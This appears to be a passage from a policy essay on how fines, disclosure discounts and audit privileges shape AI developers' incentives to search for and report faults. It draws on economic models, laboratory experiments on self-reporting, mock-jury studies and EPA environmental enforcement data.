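Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, had already reached a similar conclusion about crimes by employees. In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees break the law when the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities catch one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. When the firm does monitor them, only three break the law but the authorities catch half of them, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two crimes but raises the firm's expected fines, however large each fine is.

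With other numbers, monitoring can save the firm money. If it cuts the crimes to two and the authorities catch one in three, the firm expects to pay two thirds of a fine, which is a third of a fine less than it would without monitoring. The net effect of strict liability on monitoring is therefore uncertain. Even in this example, the firm saves too little. Monitoring prevents three crimes, so the fine would have to be nine times the harm from one crime for the firm's saving to match society's gain. But a fine of three times the harm is enough to make the firm pay for the crimes that remain, and a fine of nine times the harm would lead it to overspend on preventing crime and cut back legitimate business.

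This is why Arlen and Kraakman want the penalty to depend on whether the firm monitored, reported and cooperated. American prosecutors do something similar with publicly traded companies. Arlen and Kahan's *Corporate Governance Regulation through Non-Prosecution* says that prosecutors rarely charge a firm that reports a crime before anyone threatens to expose it and then cooperates fully, although the firm generally still pays something. Arlen and Kahan consider the reductions offered by the federal sentencing guidelines too small to persuade larger firms to report and cooperate.

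They also point out that a fine on the firm may not change the behaviour of managers who personally benefit from weak monitoring. An AI company manager whose bonus depends on the launch date might prefer not to know about a fault, even if the company would be better off knowing.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's version better fits faults in an AI model, because they treat the firm as a single unit that doesn't know enough about itself, with no employees to deter. Misuse by customers is closer to the employee case. A developer that scans conversations and closes accounts may deter some people from misuse, but the scans also record the misuse it failed to stop.

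### Can a regulator tell how hard a firm looked?

The two-fine scheme assumes that the regulator knows whether the firm searched. Pfaff and Sanchirico think the regulator probably won't know, and if it asks, every firm has a reason to say that it searched. They suggest three things the regulator could observe instead.

One is how the regulator discovered the fault. If searches leave documents behind, a case built on such documents suggests that the firm searched. Suppose, as Pfaff and Sanchirico do, that documents turn up in 70% of cases against firms that searched and 20% of cases against firms that didn't. In the running example, the right fines are $20,000 if the regulator found the fault through a revealing document and $620,000 if it didn't. The expected fine for an unfixed fault is again $100,000 for both kinds of firm.

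The arithmetic is sound, but the policy would be hard to defend in public, because a company with a memo about the fault in its files would pay a small fraction of what a company with empty files would pay. Companies would also have a reason to write memos about tests they had barely run. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that faking this kind of evidence could be made costly enough to deter it, whereas making a false report to the regulator costs nothing in itself.

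The regulator could also treat disclosure as evidence that a firm has searched, since a firm that hasn't looked has nothing to disclose. In the example, the developer would pay $100,000 for a fault it reports and $500,000 for one that the regulator finds. It would then search, fix the faults that are cheap to fix and report the expensive ones. This relies on honest reports, and Pfaff and Sanchirico expect some firms to admit to minor harms in the hope that the regulator won't investigate their serious ones. The regulator would still need to inspect firms, because some would have good reason not to search and so would report nothing.

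Their last proposal, which they call inverse negligence, adds a fine for any fault that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. In the example, the fine stays at $200,000 for a fault that is expensive to fix but rises to $800,000 for one that is cheap to fix. A developer that searches never pays the higher fine, because it fixes all the cheap faults. The regulator needs to know what the repair would have cost, but not how hard the developer looked. With AI, the regulator might estimate that cost from how quickly the developer corrects a fault once the fault becomes public. But a developer that expected this would have a reason to make the repair look slow and difficult.

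All three methods require a reasonable estimate of how much a search raises the chance of detection. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the regulator ask the companies, since they are the ones who complain about this effect. An AI regulator would probably need different estimates for different kinds of fault, and would have to revise them as developers changed their products.

Arlen and Kraakman warn that courts judging a firm's monitoring directly may set the standard too high or too low, and can assess equipment such as cameras more easily than human effort. Similarly, a regulator could check that a developer had run a standard set of test questions, but would struggle to tell whether its red-teamers had been skilled or persistent. Arlen and Kraakman still think that a badly drafted duty to monitor is usually better than plain strict liability, which may produce no monitoring.

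Outside testers could help, because they can describe what they tried and how long they spent. But Arlen and Kraakman doubt that hired monitors solve the problem. Firms may withhold information from them, or secretly arrange for them to be lenient, whatever the contract requires. An outside tester's report is therefore better evidence of effort if the developer doesn't choose the tester, control its access or decide whether to hire it again.

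### Which AI faults developers have reason to look for

The argument against searching is strongest when a search makes detection much more likely. In the example with a single fine of $200,000, the developer searches if the regulator would catch more than 40% of unfixed faults without the developer's help. The detection rate may often be above 40% for wrong answers that users can recognise and publish, which brings them close to Shavell's case. It probably isn't for malware written with a chatbot's help, because the most revealing evidence may be in the developer's own logs.

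The case for searching also depends on whether the developer can fix what it finds. Even with the two-fine scheme, a developer gains from searching only if more than one fault in six is cheap to fix. Below that share, the search costs more than the repairs save, so it isn't worthwhile for society either. But this assumes that knowing about a fault is useless unless the developer fixes it. A developer that can't stop its model from giving certain dangerous answers could still warn users or tell other developers, so searching may benefit society even where Pfaff and Sanchirico's calculation implies that it wouldn't.

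A per-output penalty widens the difference between fixable and unfixable faults, because the total keeps growing until someone stops the outputs. In the earlier dosage case, 5,000 wrong answers at $1,000 each came to $5 million. With a detection probability of 0.2, a developer that doesn't look expects to pay $1 million. If a search would find the fault after 100 answers and the developer could correct it at once, it would owe at most $100,000, so it has a strong reason to look. If it could find the fault but not correct it, and kept the chatbot running, the search would raise the expected penalty from $1 million to $2.5 million.

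Per-output penalties should therefore encourage developers to test for flaws they expect to be able to fix, and discourage them from testing for flaws they don't. Developers usually have some idea beforehand which kind a test is likely to find. A developer could test thoroughly for wrong doses but avoid studying whether users can write prompts that bypass the AI's safeguards altogether. It could also withdraw the product or have it refuse a whole category of questions, which counts as a fix in this model, though often an expensive one.

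### Which company is responsible

In the models so far, a single firm builds the system, tests it and pays the fine. In practice, one company often trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it into, say, a medical chatbot. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies how the two companies divide the work of making the product safe.

In the model, the two companies first agree how to share the revenue. The general-purpose developer then chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. A safer product earns more, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

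In a model where a general-purpose developer and a specialist both contribute to a product's safety, a weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. In the simplest numerical case, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, with each company contributing 0.25 if they share revenue equally. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the general-purpose developer can contribute nothing, because it knows the specialist will make up the difference. The product then reaches only 0.49, and the specialist bears the whole cost of making it safe.

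This can't happen if the minimum is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached without it. Regulating both companies can also help. In the same case, requiring 0.5 from the general-purpose developer and 1 for the finished product doubles the product's safety and raises both companies' profits. The rules let each company rely on the other, which makes both willing to do more.

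Laufer and colleagues model minimum standards rather than fines for each harmful output, and the companies in their model don't search for hidden faults or decide whether to report them. Unlike a minimum standard, a fine doesn't guarantee a particular level of safety, so a general-purpose developer couldn't be as sure that the specialist would make up for its neglect. Still, a similar problem could arise if only the specialist is fined. The general-purpose developer would have less reason to look for faults, even though it knows how it trained the model and can correct a fault for every product built on it. The specialist would have more reason to look, but might find faults that only the general-purpose developer could fix, and those are the faults that a higher fine makes it less attractive to look for. A contract that passes some of the fine back to the general-purpose developer could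 help, if the specialist has enough bargaining power to insist on one.

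## Laboratory experiments on fines, care and disclosure

Unlike regulators, researchers running a laboratory experiment can change a fine while keeping everything else the same, and can count the accidents that nobody reports. Economists have used such experiments to test some of the models' predictions, usually with students who run imaginary businesses for small amounts of real money.

### Cheaper reporting, more accidents

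Murphy and Stranlund ran the experiment closest to the question of care and secrecy. Their 180 students at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, each chose how likely their business was to have an accident, from 5% to 95%. Safer choices earned less from production, falling from $3.16 at a 95% risk to $2.03 at 5%. An accident cost the student nothing unless an audit revealed it. The chance of an audit was 60% and the fine was $2.50, so hiding an accident cost $1.50 on average.

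In some rounds, students could commit to reporting any accident in return for a lower fine. The table gives the expected number of accidents among the 180 students, which Murphy and Stranlund estimated from the risks the students chose. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

| Fine for a reported accident | Students who chose to report | Reported accidents | Unreported accidents | All accidents |
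|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to report | – | – | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| $2.35 | 38 | 17.9 | 65.1 | 82.9 |
| $1.50 | 79 | 42.6 | 48.6 | 91.2 |
| $0.97 | 117 | 80.3 | 31.4 | 111.6 |

Raising the fine for a reported accident from $0.97 to $2.35 made students both more careful and more secretive. Accidents fell by about a quarter, and the number they didn't report doubled. Every student faced all three fines, in an order that varied between groups, so the change is unlikely to have another cause.

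Cutting the fine from $1.50 to $0.97 added about 38 reported accidents and removed about 17 unreported ones. Society would gain from this only if an accident did more than 2.2 times as much harm when unreported as when reported. That is more plausible in the dosage case than for a harm that is already complete when the developer discovers it.

Unlike a per-output penalty, the experiment raised the fine only for reported accidents. The fine for an accident revealed by an audit stayed at $2.50, so the extra penalty for hiding one fell from $1.53 to $0.15. A law that raised the charge for every harm, reported or not, and left the extra penalty for hiding unchanged would make hiding more expensive too. With a charge of $2.35 and an extra penalty of $1.53, hiding an accident would cost an expected $2.33, almost the same as reporting it. Students would then probably have hidden fewer accidents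 than they did in the experiment.

Reporting also changed more gradually than the models predict. If students had cared only about their average earnings, nobody would have reported at a fine of $2.35 and everybody would have reported at $0.97. Instead, 21% reported at the higher fine and 65% at the lower one. Murphy and Stranlund suspect that the students differed in their attitudes to risk, but didn't measure them.

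### When reporting costs no extra accidents

At $1.50, reporting an accident cost the same as hiding it did on average. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts that a fine at this level will bring in reports without making anyone less careful. The total number of accidents was indeed almost the same with the option to report (91.2) as without it (91.7), although the margin of error is about seven accidents either way. Fewer than half of the students chose to report, but the authorities would have learned of about 72 accidents from reports and audits together, instead of 55.

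These extra reports may have come with some loss of care. Every student played the rounds without a reporting option first, so practice may have changed their behaviour in the later rounds. Students who declined to report at the $2.35 fine faced the same incentives as before, but chose an average accident risk of 46%, compared with 51% for the whole group in the first rounds. If all 180 experienced students had chosen 46%, they would have had about 82 accidents, and the 91 accidents at the $1.50 fine would suggest a loss of care.

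Murphy and Stranlund then made students pay 20 cents to find out whether they had had an accident, a simple version of a self-audit. Students who didn't pay couldn't report, so the fine for a reported accident had to fall further to make paying worthwhile. It had to fall by much more than 20 cents, because a student pays to find out every time but benefits from the lower fine only after an accident. Murphy and Stranlund calculated that a student who cared only about average earnings would be indifferent between paying to find out and not paying if the fine for a reported accident were $0.97.

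At that fine, 94 students paid to search and committed to reporting. The expected number of accidents rose to 98.5, about seven more than without the option to report, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The extra accidents came from the discount meant to cover the search cost, not from the cost itself. When the fine for a reported accident stayed at $1.50, 66 students still paid to search, and the expected number of accidents was only 86.2. A regulator might avoid the extra accidents by subsidising searches or by charging more for faults that a firm never looked for, but the experiment tested neither.

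The experiment also left out the main worry about self-audits, that searching makes a firm easier to catch. Students who paid to search were no more likely to be audited, and no audit missed an accident. Murphy and Stranlund suggested studying this effect in a later experiment.

### The penalty for a false report

A regulator can also encourage reporting by punishing false reports more heavily. Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011), in *An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets*, studied this in a market for pollution permits. A firm in such a market needs one permit for each unit it emits, and can buy, sell or save permits. It can break the rules by holding too few permits or under-reporting its emissions, and each offence has its own penalty.

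In the model, raising the penalty for holding too few permits makes honest reporting harder to achieve, because a firm that is short of permits has more to gain from a false report. With the laboratory values, a regulator must audit at least 62% of the time to make such a firm report honestly. Raising the penalty for each missing permit from $20 to $100 increases this minimum audit rate to 75%. Doubling the penalty for each unreported unit instead, from $60 to $120, reduces it to 45%.

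Stranlund and colleagues tested part of this with 72 students in groups of eight. The students produced an imaginary good, traded permits and reported their production. In every period but the last, the penalty for a missing permit was only about a quarter of the expected permit price. The chance of an audit was 70% in one version of the experiment and 35% in another.

| Chance of an audit | Decisions with too few permits | Decisions with a false report |
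|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| 35% | 8.4% | 27.4% |

Halving the audits more than tripled the share of false reports, and production rose. Most students still held enough permits to cover the production they reported, and nearly all the cheating consisted of false reporting.

 Under-reporting let them keep permits for later periods, when the supply of new ones fell from 68 to 16 per group.

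The experiment varied only the chance of an audit, so the claim about which penalty matters still rests on the model. The low penalty for missing permits worked partly because the regulator also deducted them from the student's next allocation. Nothing similar exists for harmful AI outputs, so deterrence would depend more on the charge for harm. The model's analysis of reporting applies better to AI developers. In the final period, when saved permits are worthless, its condition for honest reporting is essentially the one derived earlier for a developer that faces a charge for harm and a penalty for not reporting it.

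### Staying silent and telling a lie

People may see failing to report and filing a false report as different choices even when they cost the same, although the two are equivalent in the models. Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, compared them in an experiment with 115 participants at the University of Queensland. Participants were fined $12 for an accident they reported and had a 50% chance of a $15 fine for one they didn't, an average of $7.50, so honesty cost them $4.50 on average.

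For 59 of the participants, reporting was voluntary. The computer asked them after an accident whether they would like to report it. The other 56 had to file a report, and could avoid the $12 fine only by stating that they had not had an accident. Participants reported 10% of accidents under the voluntary rule and 20% under the compulsory one. A simple comparison of the groups gives only weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.09), but regressions find a statistically significant difference of 8 to 10 percentage points.

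Most participants lied even under the compulsory rule. Across both groups, 47% never reported an accident, and only five people, all in the compulsory group, reported every one. Before the main task, participants had solved puzzles for a dollar each and paid themselves from an envelope of coins. Two thirds took no more than they had earned, even though they had no apparent chance of being caught. Those who took too much reported 5% of their accidents when reporting was voluntary and 18% when it was compulsory, so having to lie outright seems to have most affected the less honest participants.

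A law that requires AI developers to state each quarter whether they have had any serious incidents might therefore produce more reports than a law that only invites reports. The effect could be weaker in a company, where the person who signs the statement may not know about an incident.

Participants also became less careful once they could report accidents. The share of choices that accepted a 100% chance of an accident rose from 23% to 33%, although reporting was a bad deal financially and should not have encouraged risk. As in Murphy and Stranlund's experiment, the rounds without reporting always came first, so practice or boredom may explain the change. Friesen and Gangadharan kept the fines and the chance of an inspection fixed, so their results don't show how either affects honesty.

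In both this experiment and Murphy and Stranlund's $2.35 condition, reporting cost about 1.6 times as much as hiding. Yet Murphy and Stranlund's students reported 22% of accidents, while the Queensland participants reported 10% under the voluntary rule. This is possibly because the American students had to decide before they knew whether an accident had happened, and it may be easier to promise to report than to confess. If so, regulators might get more reports by having developers commit to a reporting rule before a launch than by letting them decide after each incident. But the experiments differed in several other ways, so this is only a guess.

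### How students differ from AI developers

Companies may be less willing than students to report when it costs them money. In the Queensland experiment, each additional correct answer in a quiz on the rules was associated with a 6-percentage-point lower chance of reporting an accident. Reporting also declined slightly from round to round. A large developer has lawyers who understand the rules, deals with regulators for years, and has far more money at stake. In the experiment, 62% of participants agreed that they were more inclined to lie when they had more to gain.

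Other differences could make companies more honest than the students were. Only the student knew about an accident he or she hid, while dozens of employees may know about a fault in an AI model. None of the three experiments included whistleblowers, angry customers or a regulator that remembered past lies. The accidents also had no victims, so students could not protect anyone by reporting them.

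The chance of an audit was at least 35% in every experiment, and the participants knew what it was. An AI developer has to guess the chance of detection, which may be close to zero for some harms. The experiments give good evidence that fines can cause both care and secrecy, but these differences make the size of each effect in the laboratory a poor guide to what a developer would do.

### How jurors treat a company that studied a risk

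A developer deciding whether to publish its red-teaming results also has to consider how outsiders will use them. The closest experimental evidence comes from mock jurors who judged car companies.

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victims' compensation. The company had calculated that preventing deaths from fuel fires was worth about $2.40 per car. The plaintiffs argued that moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 per car, would have removed the danger. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

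Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked whether jurors punish a company for making such a calculation at all. In the study, 489 jury-eligible people received different versions of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A safer design would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $4 million per life. In every version, the company had kept the old design, people had died, and a court had awarded their families $800,000 in compensation. Participants then decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi (2002) reported a follow-up with 206 people, designed to make the company's analysis look better.

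| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis using the government's value of $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer that the company never used (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

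The company that placed the higher value on life paid the most. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, suggests that jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to make the company take safety more seriously. According to the abstract of the 2000 study, the company's analysis also made punitive awards more frequent, but in the 2015 account the difference was in their size.

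Jurors may have been punishing the company for knowing more about the risk, rather than for doing the analysis. In the version without an analysis, the company thought there might be some risk but didn't believe it was significant. Many people would blame a company more if it had calculated the expected deaths and gone ahead. MacCoun accepts the basic finding in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, but suggests that it may partly reflect a clash between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice. MacCoun also notes that such simulations can show that a bias exists, but not how large it is in real trials.

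Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticises the wider programme of jury research that included Viscusi's study. Exxon funded most of that research and cited it in its own litigation. Vidmar objects that the mock trials were very short and left out parts of a real trial, such as the defendant's arguments about damages. Real punitive awards are also uncommon. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, only about 7% of them in product liability cases. Independent replications of Viscusi's experiment are hard to find, so the exact awards in it deserve little weight.

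A developer that finds a dangerous fault through red-teaming, estimates the harm and launches anyway is in much the same position as Viscusi's car company. A developer that fixes the fault before launch is in a different position, which the experiment did not test. In the follow-up, jurors who heard how similar studies had led to safer cars were no harsher than jurors in the no-analysis case, which suggests that context can help. A system card that describes the faults a developer fixed as well as those it left might have a similar effect.

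The rule for setting the penalty matters too. If a law fixes the penalty at $1,000 per harmful output, a jury can't raise it because a memo offended them. But the memo could still lead to punitive damages in a separate lawsuit, or help prove negligence.

Viscusi thinks verdicts like the one in 1999 led car companies to stop analysing risks. In 2014, General Motors paid a $35 million fine for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that had caused at least 13 deaths. The company had told its staff to avoid the word "defect", and its 315-page report on the failure mentioned no safety studies of the switch. This fits Viscusi's explanation, but a company might also avoid such studies because it doesn't want to pay for repairs.

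Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for companies that analyse risks by the government's methods. Plaintiffs could not use the analysis in court unless the company introduced it first. The protection would not apply if the analysis showed a safety measure was worth its cost and the company still rejected it. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could safely record that fixing a fault was not worth the cost, but not that it had rejected a repair that was.

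## Studies of environmental violations and self-reporting

Several American states already have a safe harbour for companies that investigate their own pollution. Colorado's was one of the first, and it followed a dispute with the Coors brewery.

Regulators used to believe that breweries released hardly any volatile organic compounds, which help form smog. Coors spent 18 months and $1.5 million checking, and found that brewing released about 17 times as much as the government thought, according to Reason's *Tastes Great! More Polluting!* No major American brewer's permit covered these emissions, so the state had little reason to look for them. Coors told the Colorado health department, which fined the company $1.05 million in July 1993. Volokh's *Carrots Over Sticks* calls this the largest air pollution fine the state had ever imposed. Westword's *Pollution Absolution* reports that the state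 later cut it to $237,000.

Coors therefore paid less than a quarter of the original fine, and the review had cost it six times as much as the final penalty. Other companies still had reason to take the case as a warning. In a Price Waterhouse survey that Reason cites, more than 45% of companies that audited themselves said they didn't want to audit more because the findings could be used against them. Companies were lobbying for protection at the time, so they had a motive to say this.

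### What Colorado changed

In 1994 Colorado passed a law that combined an audit privilege with immunity from penalties. Norton (1998), then the state's attorney general, explained the law in *Formal Opinion No. 98-3*. The privilege covers a company's analysis of its own conduct but not the underlying facts. If an audit report says that a holding tank is 25 years old and should be replaced within ten years, the state can use the tank's age but not the opinion about replacing it. The privilege doesn't cover anything a company is already legally required to record or report, and a company loses the privilege if it doesn't promptly correct the problems it found.

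A similar rule for AI would protect a memo arguing that a medical chatbot needed another month of testing, but not the chatbot's logs if the law required the developer to keep them.

The immunity covers civil and administrative penalties, and penalties for criminal negligence, when a company promptly reports a violation and works with the state to correct it. Coors officials told Westword that the immunity would have helped them. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) objected that a state running federal pollution programmes must be able to penalise any violation. Norton replied that the legislature had only written into law the leniency prosecutors could already show.

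### The EPA's Audit Policy

The EPA responded to the state laws with its own policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. The agency divides a fine into two parts. One takes back what the company saved or earned by breaking the rule, and the other, called the gravity component, is the punishment.

According to Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), the EPA waives the whole gravity component of the penalty if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit programme, discloses it within 21 days without prompting, corrects it within 60 days, takes steps to prevent a repeat and cooperates throughout. A company that meets the other conditions but finds the violation some other way gets 75% off that component.

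The company still has to pay back what it gained. Repeated violations and those that caused or may cause serious harm don't qualify. The policy also doesn't stop private citizens from suing. It is only guidance for government staff, so a company cannot hold the agency to it. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) describes only a loose assurance that the EPA won't refer a disclosed violation for criminal prosecution.

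Suppose the developer in the dosage case had saved $200,000 by skipping some tests. Under a policy like this one, it would owe $200,000 instead of $5 million. But if the wrong doses could seriously hurt someone, the developer would get no discount, and faults like that are the ones a regulator most wants to hear about.

### Which companies come forward

Companies seem more likely to report their own violations after recent scrutiny from regulators. *Turning Themselves In*, an early version of a 2008 article by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, finds that facilities disclosed more under the Audit Policy if they had recently had an inspection or an enforcement action. Facilities that the EPA had singled out for closer scrutiny also disclosed more. These findings may overstate the effect of inspections, because inspectors tend to visit the facilities they suspect, and those probably have more violations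 to disclose.

The study found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, and none that audit privileges did. This counts against the argument that companies stay quiet mainly because they fear what their own documents will prove. But the effects of the two kinds of law are hard to separate. In an EPA list from 2001 that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce, 20 states had both, five had only a privilege, and only Rhode Island had immunity alone. So the apparent effect of immunity is mostly the effect of having it alongside a privilege. In addition, the disclosures the study counted were made to a federal agency, whose penalties a state cannot waive.

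By contrast, Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to disclose violations. The study compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. Large companies disclosed more often than small ones.

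The choice of comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. The EPA had caught every company in Stretesky's second group, presumably often through inspections. If inspections frighten some companies into confessing and expose others, both groups will have had many inspections, and comparing them will show little difference. Short and Toffel also looked at individual facilities, where the link between an inspection and a confession should be easier to see than across a whole company.

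This can't be the full explanation, though. Toffel and Short describe a 2005 study by Stretesky and Gabriel that also used violators caught by regulators as its comparison group and found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. Stafford's *Should you turn yourself in?* likewise finds that hazardous-waste facilities with frequent inspections were more likely to disclose. On balance, the evidence suggests that inspections increase disclosure.

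### What they disclose

By October 1999 about 670 organisations had used the Audit Policy, and the EPA presented this as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 self-reported violations, from 137 cases under the policy between 1994 and 1999, with the violations that the EPA had pursued by its usual methods over the same years.

| How the case arose | Violations about reporting or record-keeping | Average fine per violation, before any discount |
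|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it | 91.5% | $5,674 |
| EPA's own proceedings | 17.7% | $17,800 |
| EPA case in court | 3.6% | $527,236 |

Most of the disclosed violations concerned paperwork, and very few companies disclosed illegal emissions. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed that it had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. Three large cases, including GTE's, account for over 40% of the disclosed violations, but even if each case counts only once, more than 70% concern paperwork.

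This seems to fit the prediction that firms hide their largest incidents first, but there are other explanations. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, so the worst ones could not have appeared among the disclosures. Missing paperwork is also probably easier to find than a leak. A company that admits to illegal emissions may face private lawsuits, which are less likely over a form it filed late. Some companies may have disclosed small violations to distract the EPA from large ones. Others may have found serious violations, fixed them and told nobody, which would make them careful as well as secretive.

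Pfaff and Sanchirico also offer an explanation based on how the discount works. Let *F* be the full fine, *x* the gravity component's share of it, and *p* the chance that the EPA finds the violation by itself. A company that discloses pays (1 − *x*)*F*, and one that stays silent expects to pay *pF*. Disclosure is cheaper when:

x > 1 − p

GTE's failure to notify saved it only $52,264, while the gravity component was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total fine. Disclosing was worthwhile if the EPA had more than about a 2% chance of finding out on its own. For a factory that saved so much by not treating its waste water that half of its fine is repayment, disclosure saves money only if the chance of detection is above 50%. The few cases with the necessary figures fit this account. Pfaff and Sanchirico had a breakdown for seven cases besides GTE's, and in five of them repayment was 2% of the fine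 or less.

This condition does not depend on the size of the fine. In the earlier example, where the penalty for silence was fixed at $1 million, raising the charge for harm eventually made hiding cheaper than reporting. If reporting instead earns a fixed percentage off, doubling the charge doubles the cost of both options, so the choice between them stays the same. Raising a per-output penalty with a proportional discount should therefore not make a developer more secretive, provided that disclosure has no other costs. Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so in practice the condition would be stricter.

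### Whether they improve

A discount for disclosure might also make companies less careful. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, shows how. Suppose a facility that neglects the rules has a 50% chance of committing a violation, the regulator discovers 40% of violations, and the fine is $500,000. Neglect then costs the facility $100,000 on average. Now suppose the regulator offers to settle for $60,000, including the clean-up, if the facility finds the violation in a $10,000 audit and reports it. Neglecting the rules, then auditing and reporting any violation, costs only $40,000 on average.

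A facility that could comply for $70,000 used to do so but now stops. A facility that would need $150,000 never complied, but it now finds, reports and cleans up its violations. The discount lowers the cost of breaking the rules, as it did for the students in Murphy and Stranlund's experiment, so it can't by itself persuade anyone to start complying. The environment may still gain from the extra clean-ups, and compliance can rise if inspectors shift time from facilities that report to those that don't.

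Inspectors seem to have changed where they went. Stafford followed about 9,500 hazardous-waste facilities from 1992 to 2001 and found that inspections were less likely in states with a self-disclosure policy. This makes compliance difficult to measure, because inspectors can only record violations at facilities they visit. The records of disclosures are incomplete too. The EPA's regional office for the Great Lakes area listed 31 disclosure cases on its website, but only seven of them appeared in the national docket.

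Toffel and Short dealt with part of this problem by asking how often an inspection found nothing wrong. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed a violation with others in the same industry with the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the previous two years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act.

After disclosing, facilities received 21% fewer inspections than the matched group. The drop was 27% for facilities with clean recent records, but there was no detectable drop for those with recent violations. Inspections of disclosers were also "more than twice as likely" to find no violations. This must refer to the odds, because 85% of inspections in the sample found no violations, and that share can't double. Doubling the odds would raise it to about 92%.

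Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors may simply have been more lenient with companies that had reported their own violations. A 2008 version of their paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, used a measure that depends less on inspectors' judgment. It found that self-reporting facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the improvement appeared only among those with good records. The published article (2011) concludes that regulators treated self-reporting as a sign that a firm was policing itself well.

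The evidence is inconsistent on which facilities get fewer inspections after disclosing violations. *Should you turn yourself in?* also finds that disclosers were less likely to be inspected afterwards, but in that study facilities with good records benefited less than those with poor ones. One study concerns hazardous waste and the other air pollution, and different officials may respond differently to the same disclosure.

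These results also don't show that disclosing made anyone more careful. Toffel and Short matched facilities on their records but not on their managers' intentions. A company that has just appointed a conscientious safety director might both disclose violations and improve because of the appointment. Whether disclosure caused the improvement hardly matters to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, but it matters a good deal to a legislator who wants to know whether a safe harbour would change how AI developers behave.

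### Fines on paper mills

The best-known study in this field of how fines affect care found a surprisingly large effect. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills were in 23 regulatory jurisdictions, most of them run by state agencies. Each month, the mills reported their discharges of two common pollutants into rivers and lakes. They reported 423 violations, for which regulators imposed only 24 fines. The fines averaged $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation when spread across all 423.

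In the year after a mill was fined, violations across the state fell by about two thirds. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others. Mills apparently watched what happened to each other and concluded that the regulator was serious. The effect weakened to about 27% in the second year. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

Fines tend to follow bad years, so some improvement might have happened anyway. Shimshack and Ward controlled for differences between states, seasonal patterns, earlier emissions and each mill's usual behaviour. A simple comparison of years following a fine with other years gave a similar result, with a 62% lower violation rate. Even so, the estimate depends on 24 fines imposed by eight authorities.

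The larger difficulty for the question of secrecy is that the mills supplied the data. If a fine frightened them into falsifying their reports, violations would appear to fall while the rivers stayed just as dirty. Shimshack and Ward recognise that this would exaggerate the effect of fines, and looked for signs of it in several ways:

- If mills hid violations when nobody was watching, they should have reported more of them in months with an inspector present. The difference was small and not statistically significant.
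- In the year after a fine, mills reported similar compliance whether or not an inspector was there.
- Using only the months with an inspection did not significantly change the estimates.
- Missing reports were no more common after high emissions or inspections.

These checks make widespread lying less likely, but they are weaker than they look. The law did not allow purely random inspections, and inspectors had to discuss their plans with the mill's managers before starting. Only about 40% of inspections included any sampling of the water or its effects on living things. In *The Impact of Fines, Enforcement Actions, and Inspections on Environmental Compliance*, an earlier version of the paper, Shimshack and Ward argue that a mill could fool the test only by cutting its emissions very quickly and in complete secrecy. They also say that emissions generally rise and fall with production, so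 a mill with some warning might have done this by slowing production for a few days.

A better reason to trust the reports is that falsifying them was a separate offence for which employees could go to prison, whereas the company paid the fines for pollution. Few managers would have thought it worth risking prison to avoid an average pollution fine of $48,000. The data can therefore support the conclusion that modest fines make firms more careful when honest reporting is compulsory and lying is a crime. They can't show what would happen if the fines were a hundred times larger and the penalty for lying stayed the same. Shimshack and Ward assume in the earlier version that the regulator learns of every violation, which rules out secrecy.

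A mill's task was also much simpler than an AI developer's would be. The mill measured two pollutants at a known pipe and compared the results with the limits in its permit. A developer would have to search millions of conversations and decide which answers were harmful, so it could underreport them without lying outright.

### A charge for every barrel

The American penalty for oil spills is closer to a per-output penalty, because the Clean Water Act lets the government charge for each barrel spilled. When BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in April 2010, the maximum was $1,100 per barrel under strict liability and $4,300 for gross negligence.

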